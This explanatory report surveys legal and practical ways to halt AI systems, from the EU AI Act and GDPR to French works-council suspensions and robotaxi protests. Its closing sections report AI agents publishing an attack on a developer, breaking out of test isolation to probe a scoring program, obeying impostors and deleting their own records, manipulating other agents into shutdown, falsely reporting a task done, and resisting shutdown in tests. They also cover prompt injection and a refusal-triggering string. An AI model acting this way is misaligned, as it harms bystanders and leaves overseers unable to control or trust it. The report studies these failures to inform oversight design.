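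Korea's emergency shutdown comes closest to something an outsider could use. It can be ordered when people are in danger, even if the company has not broken a rule or admitted a problem. A resident would still have to persuade the head of a government agency to act, and Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in a real emergency.

### The overseer's button and the claimant's complaint

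Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer chooses the overseer. Under Article 26, the deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under the EU AI Act, a person affected by an AI system can get an explanation under Article 86 and file a complaint under Article 85. The complaint must allege a breach of the Act, so someone harmed by a compliant system has no ground for one, even though Article 82 lets regulators act against such a system. The Act sets no deadline for deciding whether a system needs correcting. Once a regulator orders a correction to a non-compliant system, the operator can have up to 15 working days to make it. An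 agent handling 400 claims a day would process 6,000 in that time.

An affected person's best chance of stopping a system quickly may be to write to the deployer. A letter with good evidence of harm could give the deployer "reason to consider" that the system poses a risk, which would trigger the duty to suspend it. The deployer still judges the evidence, but ignoring a well-documented warning would be hard to defend if a regulator investigated later.

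The stop button and the duty to suspend are among the high-risk rules that do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment delaying these rules took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to ComplexDiscovery, so people can probably already complain about other breaches, such as banned practices. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems and will probably have little effect until the postponed rules apply.

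### Pausing the use of one person's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closer to giving affected people a stop right. Under Article 18, someone who disputes the accuracy of their personal data can require the organisation that controls the data to restrict its use while checking it. During the check, the organisation may store the data but may not use it without the person's consent, except for purposes such as legal claims and protecting other people's rights.

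A claimant who knows that an insurer's agent has the wrong medical record could use this right to halt work on the file without the insurer's consent. The restriction covers only one person's data, so a mistaken request does the insurer little harm and doesn't affect other claimants. The insurer decides when to restart because it does the checking, but it must tell the claimant before it lifts the restriction.

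The main weakness is speed. Organisations must respond without undue delay, but they have up to a month, and two more if the request is complex. An agent could settle the claim in minutes. To work as a stop right, the restriction would have to take effect when the request arrived, before the organisation checked it.

Article 21 gives people a right to object to processing for reasons specific to their situation. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. While it weighs those grounds, the person can also demand a restriction under Article 18. The right covers only processing that rests on a public task or on the organisation's "legitimate interests", so it does not apply to a lender that needs the data to carry out a contract. Direct marketing is an exception, and an objection to it always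 ends the processing.

Neither right helps someone who does not know where to send the request. A European in Scott Shambaugh's position could not have used either right against MJ Rathbun's owner during the six days when nobody knew who the owner was.

Couriers and drivers who work through apps are getting stronger protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires a human, rather than software, to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to review such a decision, and it must reply in writing within two weeks. If the platform finds that its software carries a high risk of discrimination or has infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent a repetition, which can include stopping use of the software.

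The platform makes that last decision, so workers still have no power to halt the software. Their representatives take part in evaluating its effects at least every two years. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and workers can generally rely on it against a private platform only once their own country has done so.

### American laws and bills

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, lets people ask for human review of an adverse automated decision about them, but it leaves the system running. It covers decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. However, the company chooses the reviewer and has to offer a review only where that is commercially reasonable.

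Lowenstein Sandler notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so a person who is refused a review cannot sue under it. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, considers that promise too vague and wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules.

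The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on 20 November. The Act replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The earlier law would have required companies to assess their systems' risks and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Colorado has dropped these duties, which could have helped companies catch a faulty system early, and relies more on individuals to challenge the results.

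A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a serious incident, as the bill defines it, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary took up to five days to decide. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. People harmed by a model would have to persuade a federal department to act. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, and it went to a House subcommittee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

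California's PAUSE Act, which also failed to become law, would have required a company to stop its companion chatbot from replying to a user who credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The user would not have chosen this stop and might have resented it, and the moderator would have worked for the company. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none of these laws requires the company to end a conversation.

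The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 goes further than any of these, although it concerns images and not AI systems. A person who appears in an intimate image published without consent can ask a platform to remove it. The platform must do so within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. No court is involved, but the platform judges whether the request is valid, and the program that made a fake image keeps running. Perez's survey excludes laws that prohibit outputs, so this one is not among the forty.

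The law also suits its problem unusually well, because the victim can usually recognise the harm without technical knowledge and a mistaken removal takes down one image rather than a service that thousands of people use. Many of the incidents that Perez classes as legal gaps involve deepfakes, and the law fills part of that gap for intimate images.

### Changing a decision or stopping the system

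Supporters of contestation point out that an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan can get it by contesting the decision, whereas halting the bank's system would delay everyone else who applied that day.

One wrong decision is also weak evidence that a system is faulty. Suppose one system in 50 is broken, and a broken system wrongly refuses one applicant in 10, while a sound one wrongly refuses one in 100. If an applicant proves that their refusal was wrong, the chance that the system is broken is still only about 17%. If one error were enough to halt a system, most of the systems halted would be sound.

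Errors affecting several people are much better evidence that a system is broken than a single error is. If three out of ten applicants can show that the system wrongly refused them, the chance that it is broken rises to about 91%. Perez similarly treats a halt as the response to systematic errors and a review as the response to a single one. But a company that reviews one file at a time may correct all three decisions without anyone noticing the pattern. A review right would do more for safety if someone outside the company compared the complaints and could suspend the system when they showed a pattern.

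Reviews also help only those who ask for them. If one wronged person in ten requests a review, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, 92% of the errors remain. Stopping the system protects people who don't know their rights or are too ill to use them. People who want to complain may also lack the information they need. In a comment on Colorado's rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill argues that people can't challenge a decision until they can identify its grounds. Colorado gives companies 30 days to explain the system's role. If a faulty benefits system cuts off 20 people a day, about 600 could lose their payments before the company has to explain the first case.

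Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows how late a successful challenge can come. The government used automated calculations of welfare recipients' alleged debts and began sending notices on a large scale in 2016. In November 2019 a federal court set aside the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato. By then the government had stopped raising debts by that method. Perez counts the ruling as a court-ordered stop, but it came after most of the harm to people who had spent years repaying money they did not owe.

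The two sides are partly talking about different losses. A person refused a loan is no worse off than before, so a quick review is usually enough. A person whose benefits or work account an automated system cuts off loses something they already depend on, and may miss the rent before the review ends. The useful remedy for them is to suspend that one decision until someone has checked it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court similarly required officials to hold a hearing before ending welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because of the cost of hearings and of paying people who turned out to be ineligible.

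Suspending one decision is still a stop, but it is so narrow that a mistaken stop does limited damage. Suppose a wrongful benefit cut-off costs a family 2,000 in rent arrears and fees, while paying an ineligible family for another month costs the state an unrecoverable 800. Suspending the cut-off is then worthwhile if the chance that it is wrongful exceeds 800/2,800, or about 29%. If the state can recover three quarters of the money, the threshold falls to about 9%. Colorado's Act does not require a company to suspend a decision while reviewing it, and the AI Act does not require a deployer to wait for the outcome of a complaint.

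Contesting an agent's action helps least when the action takes effect at once and nobody can reverse it. Perez proposes that the law require delays for some of these actions, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable, so that an authorised person has time to intervene. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez would also require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge.

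## Case reports: workers and residents who halted software

A French employer that gives its staff AI tools without consulting the works council may have to switch them off. In companies with at least 50 employees, this elected council must give an opinion before the employer introduces new technology, according to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). The opinion is advisory, but the employer may not go ahead during the consultation. If it does, the council can ask a judge in urgent proceedings to suspend the tools.

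The judge mainly asks whether the employer had to consult the council and whether it did. The council does not have to prove that the tool has hurt anyone, which makes its case easier to win but means a court may suspend a harmless tool.

### French tools on hold

French courts have issued at least seven rulings in disputes of this kind since 2024:

| Court and date | What the employer introduced | Result |
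|---|---|---|
| Paris, January 2024 | A platform for logging the time spent on each task | Employer had to consult |
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several applications containing AI, in a "pilot phase" | Suspended |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI tools at a press group | Suspended |
| Paris, September 2025 | A new version of a staff chatbot, and a generative AI platform | Chatbot allowed, platform suspended |
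| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two programs for recording skills and assigning staff | Suspended |
| Paris, February 2026 | A voluntary trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No duty to consult |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an editorial assistant at a media company | Suspended |

In the first Nanterre case, the company refused the council's repeated requests for a consultation. The council sued in June 2024, and the company opened a consultation that September, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*. But staff kept using the tools, so the council sued again. The company argued that it was only experimenting. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French labour-law weekly, reports that the judge rejected this defence because all the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. About eight months after the first lawsuit, the judge suspended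 the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of infringement.

The second Nanterre case went faster. CS Group France, an IT company with almost 2,000 employees in France, wanted to replace Whoz, a program that two of its business units used to record skills and produce CVs. The council asked for a consultation on 17 September 2025, sued on 21 November and won on 29 January 2026, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026). The order came 134 days after the request, but the company had voluntarily paused the rollout while it waited for the ruling.

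CS Group argued that Whoz already used AI, and the judge agreed. On the evidence, the new programs did not do much more than the old one. But the company now planned to use them for the whole workforce, and managers would draw on the data in annual reviews and when assigning people to projects. The judge decided that this affected working conditions enough to require consultation.

If CS Group had ignored the suspension, it would have owed €500 a day for up to 90 days, starting a month after it received the order, for a maximum of €45,000. At €30 an hour, a program that saved 2,000 employees one minute each per day would be worth about €1,000 a day, twice the penalty. Companies presumably follow orders like this because a court issued them rather than because of the penalty.

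The employer keeps the authority to restart the tools. A consultation may delay a launch by a month, or by two if the council brings in an expert, according to an article on Mondaq that advises employers. After that, the employer can switch the tools on even if the council objects. The council therefore gains time and information, but it cannot keep a tool off indefinitely or insist on changes.

The press group in Créteil appears to be Infopro Digital, because the journalists' union SNJ quotes the same sentence from a ruling against that company. Management had told the council that generative AI was not a new technology. The group had to deactivate every generative AI tool it had given its staff, a much broader stop than the one at CS Group. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal held, possibly in the same dispute, that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, however common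 it is elsewhere.

### Suspension without proof of danger

The dispute at France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, is the most likely of these cases to be a false stop. About 800 employees had been using a generative AI platform since 2024, and in February 2025 the company told its works council that it would open the platform to all employees. The council then demanded a consultation. In September, a judge in Paris suspended the rollout while conceding that its effect on staff was not precisely known. The judge let a new version of the company's chatbot go ahead because the technology had not changed and the company had consulted the council about the first version.

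In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor at the business law firm, criticises the suspension. He argues that a council should have to show a foreseeable risk, not just a suspicion. Staff had used the platform for months, which left time to identify any effects. He also points out that suspending a tool always has drawbacks, and thinks judges should weigh them against what a late consultation can still achieve.

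Suspending a tool can be expensive. Suppose a court takes a tool away from 800 people for two months (40 working days), and the tool had saved each of them ten minutes a day, worth €5. The suspension costs €160,000. To justify that on safety grounds, the consultation would need, for example, a 10% chance of preventing a loss of €1.6 million. If the employer had consulted before launch, it might have lost the same two months, but nobody would have had to give up a tool they were used to.

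But a council would find Loiseau's test hard to meet. As he says, the expert comes after the consultation has begun, so a council that must first prove a risk has to do it without the expert's help. The Paris judge also did consider whether a late consultation was still useful, and found that the company could take the council's opinion into account in its final decision.

In February 2026, a Paris court ruled against a council whose employer had offered Copilot 365 to volunteers for four months. The council had appointed an expert, which would have forced a consultation. The court found that the employer had not yet decided to adopt the tool and that the council's fears about job losses and heavier workloads were hypothetical. It added that higher productivity is not in itself a danger to health, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*.

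The threat of a suspension also gives councils leverage. In the first Nanterre case, the council requested both a suspension and more documents in the same lawsuit. A council could instead use the threat to win concessions on pay, although the published accounts of these cases do not mention one that did. Employers can weaken the threat by informing the council early. CMS reports that some recent collective agreements require this before a software trial starts, and that councils that know about a trial are less inclined to demand a consultation.

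### Consent in Germany

German works councils have a stronger formal right. For some matters, including rules of conduct and technology that can monitor employees, an employer needs the council's agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can ask a labour court for an injunction if the employer goes ahead without it.

One council failed to halt the use of ChatGPT at a global medical technology manufacturer, which had published guidelines that allowed staff to use AI tools at work. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that use was voluntary and that employees had to use and pay for private accounts. The council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to ban the tools and make the company take the guidelines off its intranet, but the court refused in January 2024. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk that the employer would monitor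 employees, because they reached the tools only through a browser and their own accounts. Buse's *ChatGPT & co. at work* explains that the guidelines did not need the council's consent either.

That reasoning makes sense for a right that protects employees from surveillance, but it gives employers an odd incentive. A company may need the council's consent to provide its own monitored AI accounts, but not to let staff use private ones, where it has less control over what they type. Customers whose data end up in a private account might prefer the monitored version. In France, by contrast, the Paris Court of Appeal held that the company still had to consult even though employees had already used AI on their own initiative.

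Unions can also bargain for powers the law does not give them. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios bars the studios from requiring a writer to use AI software. This is a right to refuse, like the one in *Whirlpool*, because the studios can still use the software elsewhere. Neither this contract nor the French agreements on early information let workers halt a system that others are using.

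The French table can't show how often councils succeed overall, because it includes only disputes that reached a judge and that lawyers then thought worth writing about. Councils won at least part of what they wanted in six of those seven rulings. But suppose 1,000 employers introduce AI without consulting their councils. In 950 companies the council never objects, 40 employers consult when asked, and ten cases go to court, where the council wins eight. Councils then win 80% of lawsuits, but courts have suspended the tools of fewer than 1% of these employers. If 5,000 employers had done the same and the same ten cases had reached court, the list of rulings would be identical. The rulings also don't cover what happened after each suspension, so they can't be used to estimate how often a suspension did harm.

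### Three days of Millennium

On 12 November 2024, the Swedish region of Västra Götaland began replacing its health-record systems with Oracle's Millennium. The regional director paused the launch on 15 November. Millennium is ordinary software, not AI, but this is the clearest case here of staff helping to stop a system that outsiders depended on. The region told the Swedish competition authority, Konkurrensverket, that serious problems had arisen in many areas at once and that it could not guarantee patients' safety, according to the authority's *Beslut om upphandlingsskadeavgift* (2025).

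Doctors at Södra Älvsborgs Sjukhus, a hospital in the southern part of the region, expected problems. Months before the launch, their union branch asked the hospital to introduce the system one unit at a time, or to test it as a whole first, for example on emergency care. The hospital did neither. According to Västra Götalands läkarförening's *Verksamhetsberättelse VGLF Sektion SÄS 2024* (2025), on 13 November, the day after the launch, the doctors' chief safety representative made a formal request to the employer under Section 6a of the Work Environment Act for measures to protect staff. Reports also went to the health-care inspectorate and the medicines regulator that day. Members filed incident reports and collected screenshots, and union representatives gave interviews, some of them live on air.

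The branch's account mentions no stop order by the representative, probably because the danger was mostly to patients and the Swedish stop right covers only dangers to staff. A Section 6a request has the same limit. In its guidance, the Swedish Medical Association tells representatives to leave out any risk to patients that is not also a risk to staff (Sveriges läkarförbund, 2023). The doctors therefore had a formal power to act on their own exhaustion, but not on the risk of a prescription going to the wrong patient.

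It is hard to tell how much the protests contributed. heise online's *Scrapping the millennium* attributes the halt to "massive and vociferous protests from staff", and the union branch also credits its own work for the pause. The region gives patient safety as its reason. These accounts are compatible, because doctors and nurses were the people who could see what was going wrong with patients' records. Their complaints also had few steps to pass through, because the region had set up local command centres to deal with problems and a central one, in direct contact with Oracle, for those the local centres could not solve.

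The Work Environment Authority did not inspect the hospital until 17 December, 34 days after the formal request and a month after the pause. Its later order dealt with crisis support, not the software. It required the hospital to make sure that employees knew how that support was organised, according to Västra Götalands läkarförening's *Verksamhetsberättelse Sektion SÄS VGLF 2025* (2026).

The pause seems to have done little harm, because the launch covered only part of the region and the old systems were still available. Some departments had already resorted to pen and paper while Millennium was running. If the region had permanently shut down the old systems on the first day, the director would have had a much harder choice on the third day.

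Politicians, not the director, decided whether to restart Millennium. In November 2025, a group the director had appointed, which met union representatives during its work, recommended that the region give up Millennium and buy a modular system. The regional assembly agreed on 17 February 2026, fifteen months after the pause. The region wrote off 1,326 million kronor, as its auditors report in Västra Götalandsregionen's *Regionstyrelsen* (2026). The whole sum should not be counted as the cost of the stop, since the money was already spent and running an unsafe system would not have earned it back. The stop was expensive only if Oracle and the region could have made Millennium work at a reasonable cost, and nobody has shown whether they could have.

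There are signs that the stop was justified. An outside review by the accounting firm KPMG found that the region had not prepared properly. *Regioninfo mars 2025* (2025), from the political party Vänsterpartiet Västra Götaland, summarised the review as finding that the region had put the timetable ahead of testing and training, and that many people on the project did not feel able to voice their objections fully. The three days in November therefore look less like a quick reaction than the result of problems the region had long had the chance to address. If people on the project had had the right to escalate their objections before the launch, and someone outside it had been obliged to answer, the region might have avoided the stop.

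In December 2024, twenty doctors in Skåne, in southern Sweden, published an open letter asking the region to cancel its launch of Millennium, planned for March 2025. Skåne postponed the launch until after the summer, though the failure in a nearby region probably influenced that decision more than the letter did. Several Finnish health districts had halted a planned introduction of the software in 2021, after hundreds of doctors criticized it.

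Introducing a system gradually does not prevent such disputes. In 2013, after trials at three health centres, Skåne was moving two or three centres a week to a different record system. The doctors' association in Malmö still wanted to halt the rollout and complained to the Work Environment Authority about serious problems for staff, according to Läkartidningen (2013), the Swedish doctors' journal. But stopping a gradual rollout like this one in its third week affects perhaps a dozen health centres and leaves the others as they were.

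At Södra Älvsborgs Sjukhus, the pause did not repair relations between staff and management. The union branch describes a deep crisis of confidence in management and says many who worked on Millennium hesitate to get involved again. Some ask why managers who ignored them before would listen now. If the staff who know a system best stop taking part, fewer people will be there to notice faults at the next launch.

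### Cones and cordons

In July 2023, San Francisco activists discovered that they could disable a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. No law gave them this power. The group behind the protest, Safe Street Rebel, objected to a proposal to let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid services in the city, and invited other residents to join in.

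The activists used these stops as bargaining leverage. They objected to the cars in general, partly because the cars blocked traffic and emergency vehicles, but they did not claim that each car they disabled was about to hurt someone. If a stop is correct only when the car is about to hurt someone, most of these were false alarms. Waymo called the protest vandalism. The protest did not achieve its immediate aim, because state regulators approved the expansion on 10 August.

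The damage was small because each cone stopped only one car, and anyone could undo the stop by removing the cone. Each stop also needed a person in the street, so disabling 300 cars at once would have taken about 300 people. But a car stopped in a traffic lane can delay an ambulance, so the protest could have caused the same harm the activists complained about.

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, after one of its cars had dragged an injured pedestrian along the street. The department had the legal power to stop the whole fleet and to decide when it could return. Residents could stop individual cars with traffic cones, but they had neither of those powers.

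California has since given local emergency officials a narrower power. They can send a company an electronic order to clear its driverless vehicles from an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency workers within 30 seconds. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, about six months after stalled robotaxis obstructed fire crews during San Francisco's power cut.

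The order makes the cars leave instead of stopping them where they are, which is the right choice when a stationary car is the problem. It covers one area, so passengers elsewhere keep their rides. A company that ignores an order could have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

The deadline for the cars to leave is less clear. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies must clear them from the zone within two minutes, while California Insider's wording could mean the company has two minutes to give its cars the instruction. At 15 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in two minutes, which is enough to leave the scene of a house fire but not a blackout covering a third of the city. A car stuck in traffic or without a mobile connection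 may not leave, and someone will then have to move it by hand.

Only officials can send the order, so a resident who sees a robotaxi blocking a fire engine has to tell one of them. The delay is probably worth accepting for an order that affects a whole neighbourhood, because officials know where the fire engines are heading and answer to the city for a mistaken order. For a single car stopped across a driveway, going through officials would be slow and would distract them from the emergency. A button on the car that made it pull over to the nearest safe place would suit that case better, and a prankster who pressed it would delay only one ride.

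## Tests and incidents: stopping an AI agent from outside

A San Francisco resident can see which robotaxi is blocking the street and read the company's name on its door, but someone harmed by a software agent may see only an account name. Even if they find the agent, it may be built to ignore them, and the people who could halt it may each control only one part of it.

### Finding out whose agent it is

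Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, and its maintainers require every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. Scott Shambaugh was applying this rule when he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published an attack on him eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, according to a follow-up post to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. It later apologised but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

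Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* points out that no company could shut such agents down centrally. Owners did not have to register them either. Shambaugh could only publish an appeal for the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. He asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control without revealing a name.

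The owner eventually came forward, but finding them sooner might not have been enough to stop the agent. When the agent reported comments to them, the owner usually gave replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". After it told them about the angry reaction to its post, they told it to act more professionally and left it running. Its GitHub account went quiet only around the time Shambaugh requested a shutdown.

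*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. An owner who directed the attack could start another agent after a stop, and if a human wrote the post, there was no agent to stop.

Some bystanders seem to have tried to stop the agent themselves. Commenters on Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled its GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. The agent switched between several companies' models, so the string could have stopped it only some of the time. It apparently didn't stop the agent, but the commenters thought it explained why Claude broke off when Shambaugh asked it about his own case.

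In July 2026, the security team and AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. It had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Perez recounts, from OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, that the agents set up a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

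Hugging Face could act without anyone's consent because the agents were attacking computers it controlled. It stopped the intrusion but could not order a halt to the test, which it did not know about. Until OpenAI connected the intrusion to the test, any other company the agents attacked would have had only its own defences. Shambaugh could keep the agent's code out of matplotlib, but the attack on his reputation appeared on a website he did not run. A stop right matters most in cases like his, where the agent can do harm without using anything the victim controls.

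### Why agents ignore strangers

Developers generally build agents to take orders from the company that trained the model, the deployer and the user. The agent is supposed to treat everything else it reads, including web pages and other people's emails, as information. Otherwise anyone could take control of the agent by putting an order in text it will read, an attack known as prompt injection. According to Staufer and colleagues, security researchers found in 2025 that text on a malicious web page could work as a command to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. An email telling an insurer's agent to stop work on a claim looks the same to the agent whether the claimant or a fraudster wrote it.

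*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do with such messages. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents with their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner with administrative control, and everyone else was a "non-owner".

One researcher emailed two of the agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner. He wrote that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts and that the agents should stop listening to this person. Both refused, which was correct because the story was false. But they checked the story by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account and accepted its reply as proof, so they would have kept obeying the impostor if the story had been true.

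The researcher then offered photographs and answers to personal questions, but the agents rejected these too. Doug objected that an impostor could choose what counted as proof. Shapira and colleagues consider that reasoning sound, but note that it leaves an owner who really is locked out unable to regain the agents' trust. An affected party is worse off, because even perfect proof of identity would give them no authority over the agent.

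Another agent, Ash, did give in to a non-owner with a real grievance. Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and one researcher demanded a series of remedies. Ash removed the names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it could not mute itself. The researcher had only Ash's promise to stop, which nothing enforced. After more than an hour, the owner cancelled it with one message telling Ash that the server was Ash's own, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

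### Obeying the wrong person

The same agent, Ash, obeyed a researcher who impersonated its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to match Chris's and repeated some requests that Ash had already refused. Ash refused again because the account's permanent user number did not match Chris's. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt, and Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity.

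Ash followed the impostor's orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and to accept a change of administrator. Shapira and colleagues also list a system shutdown among the orders it followed, but in their caption to the chat log they say only that Ash began preparing for one. Either way, a stranger could disable the agent and take it over by copying a name. Deleting the files went well beyond stopping the agent, because it destroyed records that might have shown what Ash had been doing.

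Strangers can also work through other agents. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a written constitution and keep a link to it in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher then added an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. If agents honoured stop requests from one another, a single compromised agent could halt many others.

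Even an honest request can lead an agent to stop the wrong thing. A non-owner asked Ash to protect a secret in an email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its entire email set-up, to the owner's detriment. It then reported that the secret was gone, though anyone with access to the mailbox could still have recovered it. A person who asks an agent to stop therefore needs confirmation from a source other than the agent.

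The researchers in these case studies were looking for failures, so the studies show what can happen but not how often. They also don't show which model handles strangers better, because the researchers tried different tricks on Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, than on Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the weaknesses are easy to reduce. For example, putting the owner's permanent Discord number in Ash's instructions would have made the false name much less likely to work, at least on Discord.

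Better judgement by the agent would help, but probably not enough. Suppose an agent receives 100 stop requests a month, of which five are genuine, and judges 90% of them correctly. On average, it obeys 4.5 genuine requests and 9.5 fake ones, so about two thirds of its stops are mistakes. At 99% accuracy, the share falls to 16%. But an attacker can keep rewording the message, and after 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of fooling even the more accurate agent at least once.

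Perez concludes that a separate system should check who sent a stop command and whether they have the authority to give it. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so something outside the model has to enforce the command.

### Six places to apply a halt

The six sites on Perez's list differ in who controls them and in what a halt leaves behind:

| Where the halt applies | Who usually controls it | What the halt leaves behind |
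|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| The program's connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
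| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Current export controls limit who can buy chips, not what buyers run on them |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | The cut may damage logs, and effects elsewhere remain |

Suppose MJ Rathbun's owner used models from three providers, and each had an independent 50% chance of acting on a complaint. The chance that all three would cut the agent off is one in eight, and a single remaining provider would be enough to keep it running. Halting the virtual machine that ran the program would have stopped the agent whatever the providers did. If the owner rented that machine, the hosting company could have switched it off, but Shambaugh had no way of knowing which company to ask.

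A halted agent may also leave programs running. When a non-owner asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background scripts with no instruction to stop and reported that the setup was complete. Cutting off the model would not have stopped the scripts, because they no longer needed it. Shutting down the server would have stopped them, but doing so in a hurry might have lost the logs.

None of the six halts reverses what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments, and any records it altered stay that way until somebody corrects them. For Shambaugh, an immediate stop would have prevented further posts but left the first one online, so he also needed someone to take it down.

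Perez acknowledges that the list is incomplete. The agents in the OpenAI test communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change. Closing that channel would have been another way to break up the attack. The service an agent is trying to use can also refuse its requests, as Hugging Face did, and this may be the place where outsiders can most often stop an agent.

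For physical equipment, the best place for a stop control may be the most basic one, the equipment itself. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child cannot give the agent an order or call its provider's technical staff, but could use a manual control on the oven, which Perez wants such equipment to have.

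When halting an AI agent requires several companies to act together, someone has to coordinate them. The response to the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in November 2008, shows the risk of relying on goodwill. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain the worm, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything". Perez would require the companies behind an agent to agree on a plan for halting it before they deploy it. None of the laws in Perez's survey covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployment runs on.

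A site that is easy to control can still be a poor place to stop one agent. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission. That could be useful in a catastrophe, but one person's complaint would hardly justify withholding permission from processors that thousands of other people are using. A similar problem of scope led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everybody in June 2026.

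### Stop buttons that only users can press

Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four autonomous agents: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Even when an agent has a stop button, there may be no user there to press it. Six of the 30 products let a business set up agents that start work when, for example, a new email arrives, and then run with nobody involved. Comet and a similar product, Browser Use, give the user little chance to intervene between the request and the result.

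Twelve of the 30 products offer no usage monitoring, or only notify the user when they reach a limit. A customer who complains about one of these agents may know more than its user about what it has just done.

Staufer and colleagues drew their findings from public documents and did not test the agents. Some products may have stop controls that their makers never described, but these would be of little use to outsiders, who mostly have to rely on the same documents. Some products will also have changed since the index closed at the end of 2025. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

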